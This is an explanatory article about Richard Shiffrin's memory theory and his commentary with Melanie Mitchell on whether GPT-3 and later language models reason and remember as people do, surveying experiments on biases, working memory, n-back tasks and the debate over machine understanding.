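# Richard Shiffrin on whether large language models understand as people do

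## Shiffrin's theory of memory and the GPT-3 study he commented on

Richard Shiffrin (born 1942) is an American psychologist at Indiana University who builds mathematical models of human memory. In 1968 he and Richard Atkinson, his doctoral adviser at Stanford, published an account of short-term and long-term memory that still appears in introductory textbooks. He and his collaborators have since developed it into a series of computer models of how people retrieve memories. His main published statement on large language models is *Probing the psychology of AI models* (Shiffrin and Mitchell, 2023), a short commentary written with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, usually with further training afterwards. The commentary responds to an experiment reported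 in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023). Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI had introduced in 2020, tests that psychologists had designed for people.

The experiment was about mechanism, the internal process that produces an answer. A person and a machine can give the same answer for quite different reasons. Memory theorists have long faced a version of this problem because nobody can watch a memory being retrieved, and Shiffrin has spent his career using people's responses to work out the processes behind them.

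### Traces and control processes

Atkinson and Shiffrin's 1968 chapter was mainly about what they called control processes, the strategies a person chooses for using memory, such as rehearsing a list or selecting a cue to search with. Researchers mostly cite it, though, for its distinction between short-term and long-term memory. Malmberg, Raaijmakers and Shiffrin make this point in their opening article for *Recognizing Five Decades of Cumulative Progress in Understanding Human Memory* (2019), a special issue of *Memory & Cognition* for the chapter's fiftieth anniversary.

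*Computational Models of Memory* (Cox and Shiffrin, 2026), an encyclopedia entry that Shiffrin wrote with Gregory Cox of the University at Albany, sets out the theory's vocabulary. In the models it describes, the basic unit is the memory trace, a stored representation of some piece of information. An event trace records what happened together with its context (where, when and with whom). A knowledge trace has lost its particular context because the person has met the information in many settings. For example, someone may know that Laos is landlocked without recalling the geography lesson that taught it. The memory of that lesson, if it survives, is an event trace.

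Traces also differ in how active they are. A person can use a short-term trace immediately, but it fades within seconds or minutes unless rehearsal or a cue in the surroundings maintains it. This need for maintenance limits how much a person can hold at once. Working memory is the small, temporary store where people hold and manipulate information while they think, and control processes operate there. Long-term memory is the lasting store of a person's events and knowledge. Cox and Shiffrin compare it to a gigantic library without a precise index, so a person can fail to find a trace that is still stored. Shiffrin and his collaborators have therefore explained most long-term forgetting by interference and failed search, and much less by decay.

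Information moves between the stores in both directions. When a person sees the letter Q, long-term knowledge about its sound and use immediately joins the lines and curves in the short-term trace, so the resulting event trace already contains knowledge. Events can also change knowledge. For example, hearing a familiar word used in a new sense adds to what the listener knows about its meaning. On this account, knowledge accumulates from many stored events, although Cox and Shiffrin consider the details of how repeated events become knowledge an open question.

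Retrieval starts with a set of cues that form a probe, which activates stored traces according to their similarity to it. In SAM, a model Raaijmakers and Shiffrin published around 1980, a person trying to recall something then searches memory by repeatedly sampling these traces. If trace i has activation a_i, the chance of drawing it is a_i / Σ_j a_j, its share of the total activation. The person tries to recover the wanted detail from each sampled trace, and then answers, samples again or gives up.

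A later model, REM, which Shiffrin and Mark Steyvers published in 1997, shows how such a theory can be tested against data. In its standard task, people study a list of words and then say which words in a second list were on the first. REM represents each studied word as a row of numbers for features of its spelling, meaning and context. Each feature enters long-term memory with probability u and, if it enters, is correct with probability c; otherwise a random value takes its place. At test, the model compares the new word with every trace from the study list. Matching features raise a trace's activation and mismatches lower it. The average activation across traces is the word's familiarity, and the model responds "old" when familiarity exceeds one. REM uses these steps to predict how often people correctly recognize old words and how often they wrongly accept new ones, and it accounts for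 the finding that people recognize rare words better than common ones. Nobody observes the copying or the comparison, so the evidence for them is that they predict a whole pattern of successes and errors, and a score alone would not be enough to establish them.

### How GPT-3 works

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by having it predict each token from the ones before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that filtered web pages made up 60 percent of the training mix, and the rest came from another web collection, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. When a user types a prompt, the trained model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.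 A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At zero, the software takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer.

GPT-3 can process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, a limit called its context window. Instructions and worked examples placed there can change its answers considerably, but they don't change its parameters. Unlike a person, who stores something of an experiment they take part in, GPT-3 retains nothing of the text once it has left the window. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model that improves with examples in its prompt is learning a new task or recognizing one from its training.

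### Twelve vignettes

Binz and Schulz, both then at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, proposed treating GPT-3 as a participant in a psychology experiment. They argued that benchmark scores were becoming less informative because language models already beat people on most standard benchmarks. They also argued that psychologists had designed their experiments to distinguish between different ways of solving the same problem, which benchmark scores don't do. The study used "Davinci", the most powerful of the four versions of GPT-3 then available, mostly at temperature zero.

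They began with 12 vignettes, short written scenarios followed by a question, all taken from well-known research. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and its six errors were all ones that people commonly make. In the Linda problem, for example, the prompt described a politically active philosophy graduate, and GPT-3 judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 also gave the tempting wrong answer to all three items of the Cognitive Reflection Test. One item says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, then asks how much the ball costs. GPT-3 answered 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

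GPT-3 did better than most people on other problems. In the cab problem, 85 percent of a city's cabs are green and 15 percent are blue, and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says the cab in an accident was blue. People tend to neglect how rare blue cabs are. The probability that the cab was blue is (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 0.41, and GPT-3 answered 0.4. It was also right on a card selection problem that most people get wrong, and on three simple problems about cause and effect.

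Binz and Schulz did not accept this as evidence that GPT-3 could pass for a human participant. The vignettes are famous, so the training data may well have contained them or something close to them, a problem called contamination. Small changes of wording also produced strange results. When asked for the probability that the cab was black, in a city with only green and blue cabs, GPT-3 answered 0.2, the witness's error rate. Given the nonsensical statement that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat, it still answered that the ball costs 10 cents. The preprint of the study, which has the same title (Binz and Schulz, 2022), includes the full prompts. In one, a green object sets off a box and a yellow one does not. GPT-3 answered that the box would not have sounded without the yellow object, then that the green object alone would set it off, and then, in its explanation, that it would not.

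These altered versions are good evidence that the original answers were fragile, but weaker evidence that the errors were ones a person would not make. The paper reports no human answers to the new wordings, and a hurried reader might miss the doubled "bat" too. The last question about the box was also leading, since it asked why green alone did not work. The answer about the black cab is harder to attribute to a hurried reading or a leading question.

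### Four generated experiments

To avoid contamination, Binz and Schulz used procedurally generated tasks, in which a program writes a new version of each problem. They chose four standard experiments and converted them to text.

#### Gambles

In the largest test, GPT-3 chose between two gambles in each of more than 13,000 problems. Binz and Schulz measured performance by regret, which is the expected payoff of the better option minus that of the chosen option. Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, did better than chance but not as well as people, and the three smaller versions did no better than chance. Binz and Schulz also varied the question, the currency and the option labels on a sample of 2,500 gambles. GPT-3 again performed between chance and human level with ten of the 12 wordings, but it was not reliably better than chance with the other two.

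They then looked for six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in human choices, by comparing answers to pairs of problems. GPT-3 showed three of them:

- It favored guaranteed outcomes (the certainty effect). It took a gamble worth slightly more on average than a sure $2,400 with a probability of only 20 percent. When the same 66 percent chance of $2,400 came out of both options, so that neither was certain, that rose to 39 percent.
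- It responded to wording in terms of gains or losses (the framing effect). Starting with $1,000 and facing a sure gain of $500 or an even chance of gaining $1,000 is the same choice, in final wealth, as starting with $2,000 and facing a sure loss of $500 or an even chance of losing $1,000. GPT-3 gambled with probability 52 percent in the version about gains and 62 percent in the version about losses.
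- It gave more weight to a difference between two small probabilities, such as 1 and 2 percent, than to the same difference between larger ones.

GPT-3 did not show the other three biases: reversing its attitude to risk between gains and losses, being sensitive to how a choice is divided into stages, and weighing a difference between small sums more heavily than the same difference between large ones. The mixed result is some evidence that GPT-3 was not simply imitating human choosers. But the bias test used Kahneman and Tversky's own problems, which are among the best known in psychology, so it is much less protected against contamination than the generated tasks are.

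#### Exploring two options

In the horizon task, a player chooses repeatedly between two options that pay out varying amounts. The first four choices are forced, and the player then has either one free choice or six. A player with one free choice has no reason to try anything but the option that looks better, but a player with six can benefit from trying the less familiar option first, because what they learn will improve their later choices.

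Researchers use the forced choices to separate two kinds of exploration. In some games the player sees one option three times and the other once. A player who chooses the less familiar option more often when six choices remain is exploring in a directed way, to gain information. In other games the player sees each option twice, so neither is more informative, and choosing the one with the lower average counts as random exploration.

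GPT-3 scored better than people, with a mean regret of 2.72 against 3.24. But it showed no directed exploration, since the number of choices remaining had no detectable effect on how often it tried the less familiar option. It showed some random exploration, but did not increase it in longer games, as people do. (At temperature zero the output involves no random sampling, so "random" here describes choices that did not strictly follow the better average.) GPT-3 did better than people on the first free choice of the long games, presumably in part because it did not use that choice to gather information. People improved more from choice to choice and ended with a slightly lower regret, though the difference was not significant. A benchmark that reported only the average would have ranked GPT-3 above people without showing this difference in method.

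GPT-3 outperformed people with 11 of the 12 wordings of the task but did not explore strategically with any of them. When the story changed from a casino to investment funds but the option labels stayed the same, GPT-3 favored the familiar option even more. The preprint suggests that part of this habit arises because a system trained to predict text tends to repeat a phrase that has just appeared several times. Still, doing well at this task requires using the payouts in the prompt, and Binz and Schulz took GPT-3's performance as evidence that it could integrate new information, not only locate a task it had seen in training.

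#### Spaceships and treasure

The two-step task tests whether a player learns by habit or by planning. A player chooses a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet with probability 0.7 and the other one with probability 0.3. On arrival, the player trades with one of two aliens and may receive treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly over the rounds, while the ships' probabilities stay the same.

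Rounds in which the ship goes astray help distinguish model-free from model-based learning. If a player heads for X but lands on Y and finds treasure, model-free learning makes the player more likely to choose X again, because it repeats whatever came before a reward. In model-based learning, the player uses knowledge of how the game works, and so has reason to switch to the other ship, which usually goes to Y. If there is no treasure on Y, the predictions reverse, and the model-based player has more reason to stay with X. People show a mixture of both kinds of learning.

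In 200 simulated games of 20 rounds each, GPT-3 behaved like the model-based learner. When its spaceship landed on the planet it had not chosen, it became less likely to repeat its choice if it found treasure there and more likely to repeat it if it did not. The first effect was strong and also appeared when the researchers replaced the spaceships with a magic carpet and the aliens with genies. The second was modest (p = 0.023) and was not significant in the new story (p = 0.30). Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 took a deliberate, model-based approach, though they acknowledge in the preprint that this is at odds with its impulsive answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Their conclusion may be too strong, because GPT-3 chose between planets by name. A simple rule such as "go where treasure last turned up" could therefore produce much the same pattern without any calculation of where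 the ships tend to go.

#### Seeing and doing

GPT-3 failed the experiment on causal reasoning. An observer can normally infer something about the weather from a barometer reading, but not from one that someone has set by hand. Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer had shown that people take this difference into account, and Binz and Schulz adapted the pair's design to a story about substances in wine casks.

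The prompt listed 20 casks and which of substances A, B and C each contained. It then described one of two causal structures. In the common-cause version, A produces both B and C. In the chain version, B produces A, which produces C. The final question was how many of 20 new casks would contain C, given either that a tester had found B present or absent, or that someone had deliberately added or removed it.

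Finding B in the common-cause version is evidence that A is present, and therefore that C is likely:

P(C | B) = Σ_a P(C | A = a) P(A = a | B)

Adding B by hand cuts the link from A to B, so that B no longer carries information about A. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(B) marks an intervention:

P(C | do(B)) = Σ_a P(C | A = a) P(A = a) = P(C)

In the chain version, no arrow leads into B, so intervening on B removes no arrows and P(C | do(B)) equals P(C | B). A reasoner who takes in the causal information should therefore distinguish observing B from intervening on it in the common-cause version, but treat the two alike in the chain.

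GPT-3's predictions for interventions were correct in the common-cause version, and it rightly expected more C when B was present, but it did not expect less C when B was absent. In the chain version, people change their answers, but GPT-3 gave the same predictions as before. It had apparently not used the causal information, and Binz and Schulz judged its earlier correct answers to be accidental. The result counts fairly heavily against causal reasoning in GPT-3, but it has the least support of the four because this was the only generated experiment that the researchers did not repeat with different wordings.

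### What Binz and Schulz made of the results

Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 was, in at least some instances, more than a "stochastic parrot", a critics' term for a system that stitches together language from its training data. They thought it could serve as a valid participant in some of their experiments. They attributed its failures to how it had learned. People ask questions and act on their surroundings, whereas GPT-3 learned from a fixed supply of text, which makes it hard to learn what happens when someone intervenes. They recommended letting future systems interact with the world as well as making them larger. The experiments did not test their explanation for the failures, since they included no model that had learned by interaction. All the findings concern a 2020 model that later systems have long since surpassed.

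Binz and Schulz are more open about the limits of their method in the preprint than in the journal article. They covered only a small part of cognitive psychology, and they warned that the tasks may make GPT-3 look more intelligent than it was, because some classic experiments are too easy. In the journal article, they add that they have no settled view on whether to count GPT-3 as one participant or many, since it is a single model that learned from the writing of a great many people. For the horizon task they ran 3,200 games, as many as ten human players would have provided, all with the same model.

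## What Shiffrin and Mitchell argued about GPT-3 and human reasoning

Shiffrin and Mitchell wrote when companies were about to build LLMs into search engines and writing tools, although even the models' creators could not explain how the models worked. They agreed with Binz and Schulz that psychological experiments might help. But they were cautious about what the first experiments had established and doubted that GPT-3 reasoned the way some people do.

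### Benchmarks and shortcuts

Researchers usually evaluate a machine-learning system by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Like Binz and Schulz, Shiffrin and Mitchell were cautious about LLMs' high scores, because systems that matched people on a benchmark had rarely matched them more broadly. Many popular benchmarks also contain shortcuts, accidental regularities that let a system answer correctly without the ability being tested.

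In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe a benchmark in which the system reads a short argument and picks which of two statements fits it. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, and that someone who stole a car at 17 should still be a full citizen. The statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. The first fits, because a car thief is an example of a felon only if stealing a car is a felony.

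BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored near human level on this benchmark. A research group then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict which statement was correct. When researchers altered the dataset to remove these correlations, BERT's accuracy fell to roughly that of random guessing, so its original score was not evidence that it could follow an argument.

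Shiffrin and Mitchell called Binz and Schulz's alternative an "admirable first step". They thought that if such experiments could produce a deep understanding of LLMs, the way people evaluate AI might change completely. Their main criticism was that Binz and Schulz could not work out from their results why GPT-3 succeeded on some problems and failed on others. They considered this understandable, since behavioral scientists have used such experiments for more than a hundred years to learn how people do these tasks and still have a long way to go.

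The criticism applies more to the vignettes than to the generated experiments. In the two-step task, for example, Binz and Schulz compared GPT-3's choices with the predictions of two ways of learning. Even there, they could describe its choices but not the process that produced them.

### Four cards

Shiffrin and Mitchell's example from the vignettes is a problem that the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards on a table each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. A person must work out which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

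Only a card that combines a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel, so a person has to turn over both. The K cannot break the rule because it is a consonant, and the 4 cannot because an even number may go with any letter. Most people correctly choose the A but miss the 7, either choosing the A alone or adding the 4.

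GPT-3 correctly chose the A and the 7. But when Binz and Schulz laid out the cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, it chose the A and the K. The order makes no difference to the logic, and the K is not the card people usually choose by mistake. Both of GPT-3's answers fit the rule "choose the A and the last card". Two answers are far too few to establish that GPT-3 followed that rule, but they show how a correct answer can come from a method that has nothing to do with vowels or even numbers. Shiffrin and Mitchell drew a milder conclusion, noting that people's answers can also depend on context, but perhaps not in the same ways.

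Later models do much better. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) compares people with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a modified version of the problem. All three models beat people in English and Hebrew. In Russian, Claude and Gemini made no errors, but ChatGPT was near chance and did no better than people. Since the logic is the same in every language, ChatGPT's success in English probably depended partly on something other than logic. Claude's and Gemini's Russian results show no sign of this weakness.

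### Correlations and explicit reasoning

Shiffrin and Mitchell thought that GPT-3's human-like errors on the vignettes might reflect a real correspondence between people and LLMs. People build knowledge from vast numbers of stored experiences, and an LLM builds a representation from vast numbers of tokens. They suggested that both may use correlations in those experiences and tokens, such as which events or words tend to occur together.

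Another experiment with the card problem gives this suggestion some support. People usually find the problem easier with a realistic rule (for example, that anyone drinking beer must be over 18) than with an arbitrary one like the rule about vowels. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found this advantage in both people and several language models, including GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3. One would expect this if people and models both rely on correlations in their past experience, although they could do so by different processes.

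*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) reports that earlier GPT models made intuitive errors like those people make on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but that these errors disappeared in ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that some models' training data may have included enough similar problems for the models to solve them from memory.

Given time and motivation, some people work through a problem like this one explicitly, perhaps by using logic or imagining what they would learn by turning over a card. Shiffrin and Mitchell thought it unlikely that GPT-3 used such strategies. The strategies generally require a person to manipulate information in working memory, which, they wrote, "is not part of GPT-3."

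Shiffrin and Mitchell immediately qualified the contrast. A person reading a problem must first retrieve things from long-term memory, so what is in working memory may reflect what long-term memory has stored. On this view, even explicit reasoning starts from accumulated experience.

The data from Lampinen and colleagues partly fit the emphasis on time. Each participant had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People did badly overall, but those who answered more slowly beat chance on the realistic rules, though not on the arbitrary ones. Two of the larger language models did beat chance on the arbitrary rules. Some people may be able to reason explicitly, as Shiffrin and Mitchell say, but few seem to do so successfully on the kind of rule that GPT-3 received.

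### Working memory and the context window

GPT-3 had temporary access to anything in its context window, but that window was not a working memory in the psychologist's sense. It held far more than the handful of items a person can keep in mind, and its contents did not fade or need rehearsal. A person, by contrast, selects what to hold, transforms it, and drops what is no longer useful. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of memory systems for AI, describes the standard context window as mainly a passive, read-only buffer.

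The way a model retrieves information from the window is more like human memory. LLMs such as GPT-3 do this through a mechanism known as attention. The model gives each earlier token i a score, s_i, for how well it matches what the current position requires, and then a weight:

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

This has the same form as the sampling rule in SAM, with exp(s_i) in place of the activation a_i. However, SAM draws one trace at a time, while attention blends information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights. Hu and Lewis's *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2025) notes a similar resemblance between attention and psycholinguists' theories of how readers retrieve earlier words. Lewis also studies this resemblance in reading experiments. According to the University of Michigan's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, a model's retrieval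 patterns predict how long people's eyes stay on particular words.

An LLM also holds some intermediate results internally while computing a single token. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine was", it has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Hu and Lewis cite work by Eden Biran and colleagues, who found that the early stages of the computation may solve the first step, but the later stages often fail to complete the second. Whether this brief storage counts as working memory depends on the definition. It leaves little room for deliberately trying out choices, as Shiffrin and Mitchell had in mind.

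Many later models write out intermediate steps before they answer. On the card problem, such a model can write down what might be on the back of each card and then use these notes, because they are in its context window. The notes do some of what working memory does for a person, but they are more like notes on paper because they do not fade.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) uses the word-guessing game to argue that AI agents need a private working memory. The player who picks the word must keep it fixed without revealing it, and a model whose only store is the visible conversation has nowhere to keep the word private. Developers can attach an external memory, but other software may then do much of the managing. One prompt in the paper includes notes from past interactions and an instruction never to add, change or delete them, because the memory system does so automatically.

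### The n-back dispute

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, on the n-back task, a common test of human working memory. The participant sees letters one at a time and indicates whether each matches the letter n places earlier. In the sequence K, P, F, P, for example, the last letter is a match in the 2-back task. The researchers used 50 sequences of 24 letters for each n from 1 to 3, with eight matches in each sequence.

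They measured performance by d′, which shows how well a participant separates matches from non-matches:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of matches that the participant reports, and F is the proportion of non-matches that the participant wrongly reports as matches. The function z converts each proportion to a position on the normal curve. Someone who reports 69 percent of matches and wrongly reports 31 percent of non-matches has a d′ of about 1, and Gong and colleagues treated a fall to that level as the limit of capacity. ChatGPT reached this limit at n = 3 in three of the four versions of the letter task. People's performance also drops markedly at n = 3. Gong and colleagues suggested that the model's limit came from its architecture and that its mechanisms might partly resemble those of human working memory.

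All the letters were still in the context window, so ChatGPT could not have failed because it had lost access to them. Hu and Lewis proposed that models might be doing the wrong task. They used the same sequences but first gave each model a worked demonstration, and they asked it to name the earlier letter it was using for the comparison so they could see which task it was doing.

All eight models they tested were essentially perfect at 1-back. The weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the correct letter only 9 percent of the time on 2-back because it nearly always did 1-back instead. It still failed when the researchers corrected its answers on short practice sequences. GPT-3.5 Turbo named the correct letter 51 percent of the time on 2-back and 43 percent on 3-back. Gemma 2 27B, a model of similar ability, began with the right task but drifted toward 1-back about halfway through the sequence, and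 its earlier errors made the drift worse. Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest model, scored 99 percent on 2-back and 93 percent on 3-back. At 10-back it still named the correct letter 57 percent of the time, and it reached 72 percent after worked examples of every level from 1-back upward.

These results are a good reason to reject three as a measure of ChatGPT's memory capacity. Other limits are still possible, since even Llama's accuracy fell as n grew. Drifting from one task to another is also a failure to maintain a goal, which psychologists would count as a problem of control.

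Hu and Lewis then had the models list the n most recent letters before each answer. Accuracy rose considerably, even in the weakest models. This in effect let the models rehearse, which is one of the original control processes in Atkinson and Shiffrin's theory. A person can decide to rehearse, but here the experimenters chose the strategy and wrote it into the instructions.

Gong (2026) returned to the question in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, a study of 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters. It examined the parts of each model's attention that carry out the n-back task. On most of the matches that the models missed, these parts had attended to the correct letter, but competing letters then interfered with the decision. This suggests that misunderstanding the task was not the only source of error. Some theories attribute the limits of human working memory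 to similar interference.

The n-back task may not be a pure test of working memory even in people. *When Working Memory May Be Just Working, Not Memory* raises the possibility that people store the letters in episodic memory, which is long-term memory for particular events, and that this could explain why 3-back is harder than 2-back. If so, a model that performs like a person on the task need not have anything like human working memory.

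### Storage and control

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a wider set of tests to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They took approximate human scores from earlier research. Two of their memory tests, the operation span and the reading span, require the participant to remember items while checking sums or judging sentences.

They also tested control. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the participant sorts cards by number, color or shape and must work out the current rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong". The rule changes without warning. In the flanker task, the participant responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores the letters around it, which sometimes call for the opposite response.

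| Test (percent correct) | People, approximately | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 digits, repeated in order | 0 | 99–100 |
| 15 digits, repeated backward | 0 | 0–83 |
| Operation span | 53 | 92–99 |
| Reading span | 48 | 66–98 |
| 2-back | 91 | 68–89 |
| 3-back | 75 | 67–85 |
| Card sorting, with instructions written for people | 77 | 12–32 |
| Flanker task, conflicting letters | 93–96 | about 40–60 |

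The models were far better than people at repeating text and mostly better at remembering while doing something else. They did much worse when they had to change rules or ignore distracting letters. Picking one of the three sorting rules at random on every turn would be right about a third of the time, and none of the six models beat that with the instructions written for people. De Langis and colleagues then told the models to keep a rule after "right" and change it after "wrong", but the best score rose only to 52 percent.

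In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including stronger ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat sequences of up to 20. The models were close to perfect on all ten tests, including n-back and one that involved tracking people as they moved between cities, so difficulty with updating information is not a general feature of LLMs. The comparison still favors the models, because people had to remember material that had disappeared from the screen.

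Wang and colleagues also tried to make the models forget as people do. When they told the models that human memory is limited, the models made more errors on some tests, but the errors differed from people's. In the digit test, 87 percent of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55 percent of people's. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71 percent of the time, and the models did so 56 percent of the time. A memory theorist would want a model of human memory to reproduce both these patterns and the average score.

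Shiffrin and Mitchell's sentence about working memory still accurately describes GPT-3's design, which had no separate, limited store for selecting what to keep and what to change. But LLMs now do better than people on many tests of holding and using much information at once, so the sentence does not show that LLMs in general cannot do this.

Their doubt about explicit reasoning does not apply well to models that write out their steps. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, written reasoning raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 47 to 91 percent on flanker trials with conflicting letters. It helped much less with card sorting, where the best reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, reached 53 percent. The researchers had told Qwen3-8B to keep its rule whenever the feedback was positive, but in one of its reasoning texts it wrote that its last answer had been correct and that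 the rule might have changed anyway. These were small models, and the study did not test any model as strong as GPT-5.4 on card sorting, so it is weak evidence about how much control the best current models have.

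## The wider debate over whether language models understand

Researchers disagree about what understanding requires, so good scores on tests of memory and control do not settle whether a model understands language. Mitchell and Krakauer described this disagreement in their March 2023 essay in PNAS. They cite a 2022 survey of active researchers in natural-language processing, the field that builds software for human language. Of the 480 respondents, 51 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed that a language model "trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

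The item concerned what is possible in principle, so the result does not show how many respondents thought that GPT-3, or any other existing model, understood anything. The item also left "non-trivial" undefined. Respondents who thought that only models trained on images as well as text could understand would have had to disagree with it.

### Form and meaning

Researchers who credit LLMs with understanding mostly cite the models' performance. Two standard benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, include tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did surprisingly well on them, and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, often equaled or beat people. Scores also rose as developers added parameters and data, which led some researchers to expect that larger models would reach human-level understanding.

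Because models can use shortcuts, as BERT did, high scores alone are weak evidence of understanding. A better argument starts from the theory that a word gets its meaning from its conceptual role, the way it relates to other words and concepts. Someone understands "aunt", for example, by knowing how it relates to "sister", "parent" and "child". LLMs learn many such relations from text, and one group that Mitchell and Krakauer cite argues that they therefore probably capture important aspects of meaning. This argument does not require a model to have a body. It also fits much of human knowledge, since most people who know that Laos is landlocked have never been there.

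Opponents reply that a model trained on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. People know what a tickle is because they have felt one, whereas an LLM can only connect the word to other words. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun went further in 2022 and predicted that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained. The argument works best for words about sensations and is weaker for terms like "felony" or "prime number", which people also learn mostly through language.

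Opponents also distrust the impression that LLMs make in conversation. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas was so impressed by LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, that he thought such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". Critics call this the Eliza effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that persuaded some users it understood them. *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* (2026) suggests that the effect is so strong with LLMs because their billions of parameters are out of sight and people deal with them only through language, which leads people to describe them in psychological terms. The Eliza effect is a good reason to discount impressions, but it does not account for LLMs' test results.

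The linguist Emily Bender is one of the best-known defenders of the distinction between form and meaning. She restated it in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a debate among four groups of scientists. There she, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West describe LLMs as "simply models of word form distributions extracted from text". They argue that an LLM does not model the information a person would get from reading the text. Readers have difficulty noticing this because they cannot help making sense of fluent writing.

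Eric Schulz's group replied that this description oversimplifies how developers make LLMs. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. Schulz's group thinks the resulting models can combine concepts and criticize their own output. The group has a point about training, since ratings add information about what people wanted, beyond the distribution of words in the original text. But ratings do not connect a model to the things that words refer to, so Bender's objection about meaning still stands.

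### Several kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding depends on concepts, which they describe as internal models of things, events and their causes. Concepts let people draw analogies, consider what would have happened in other circumstances and test their ideas by acting on the world. Mitchell and Krakauer judged that the LLMs of the time lacked these abilities, apart from "limited sparks" in the largest ones.

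They compare the growth of human understanding to the history of astronomy. Ptolemy accounted for the planets' movements with an elaborate system of circles upon circles. Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and Newton then explained the orbits with gravity. Understanding of Newton's kind needs little data and few assumptions, and it makes the causes clear.

Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether an LLM could form such concepts without physical experience. They also ask whether an enormous system of correlations could serve the same purpose without concepts, and whether the correlations should still be called "spurious" if it did. They suggest that AI may already have produced new modes of understanding, in systems such as AlphaZero, which plays chess at a superhuman level, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Different kinds of understanding might suit different problems,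 just as different species suit different environments. LLMs would have the advantage on problems that require huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people on problems where knowledge is limited and the causal mechanisms are strong.

This proposal avoids a choice between yes and no, but it needs a criterion besides accuracy to separate a new kind of understanding from a useful calculation. Tide tables also give accurate predictions, and nobody credits them with understanding the sea. Mitchell and Krakauer call for new methods that would reveal the mechanisms of different kinds of intelligence, which is also what Shiffrin and Mitchell found missing from the GPT-3 study.

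### Libraries and markets

Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think the debate starts from the wrong comparison. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that people should think of large models as a technology for using information that other people have gathered, like writing, print and libraries, rather than primarily as intelligent agents.

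They also compare large models to markets, which reorganize information as well as pass it on. A price condenses many details about production and demand into one number, which a buyer can use without knowing those details. An LLM condenses its training text in a similarly useful but imperfect way. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants.

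Farrell and colleagues describe an intelligent agent as one that perceives and acts on a changing world, revises its models of that world as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. They accept that an artificial system might do all this one day, but do not think that enlarging current designs will achieve it. They attribute LLMs' fluent false statements to the models' lack of any conception of truth and falsity. Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, wrote in an April 2025 post that LLMs are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". He and Henry Farrell maintained this position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

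The comparison with libraries explains where an LLM's information comes from better than it explains what happens inside the model. People also get most of their knowledge from other people, and they still form their own concepts. Even if Farrell and colleagues are right about the social role of LLMs, whether the models also form concepts remains an open question.

### Cognitive cousins

Chandra Sripada, a professor of philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, thinks that LLMs resemble human minds more than most people suppose. In an August 2026 interview on *Mindscape*, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, he argued that an LLM is a "cognitive cousin" that processes information in many of the ways people do, rather than an alien intelligence that produces humanlike text by unfamiliar means.

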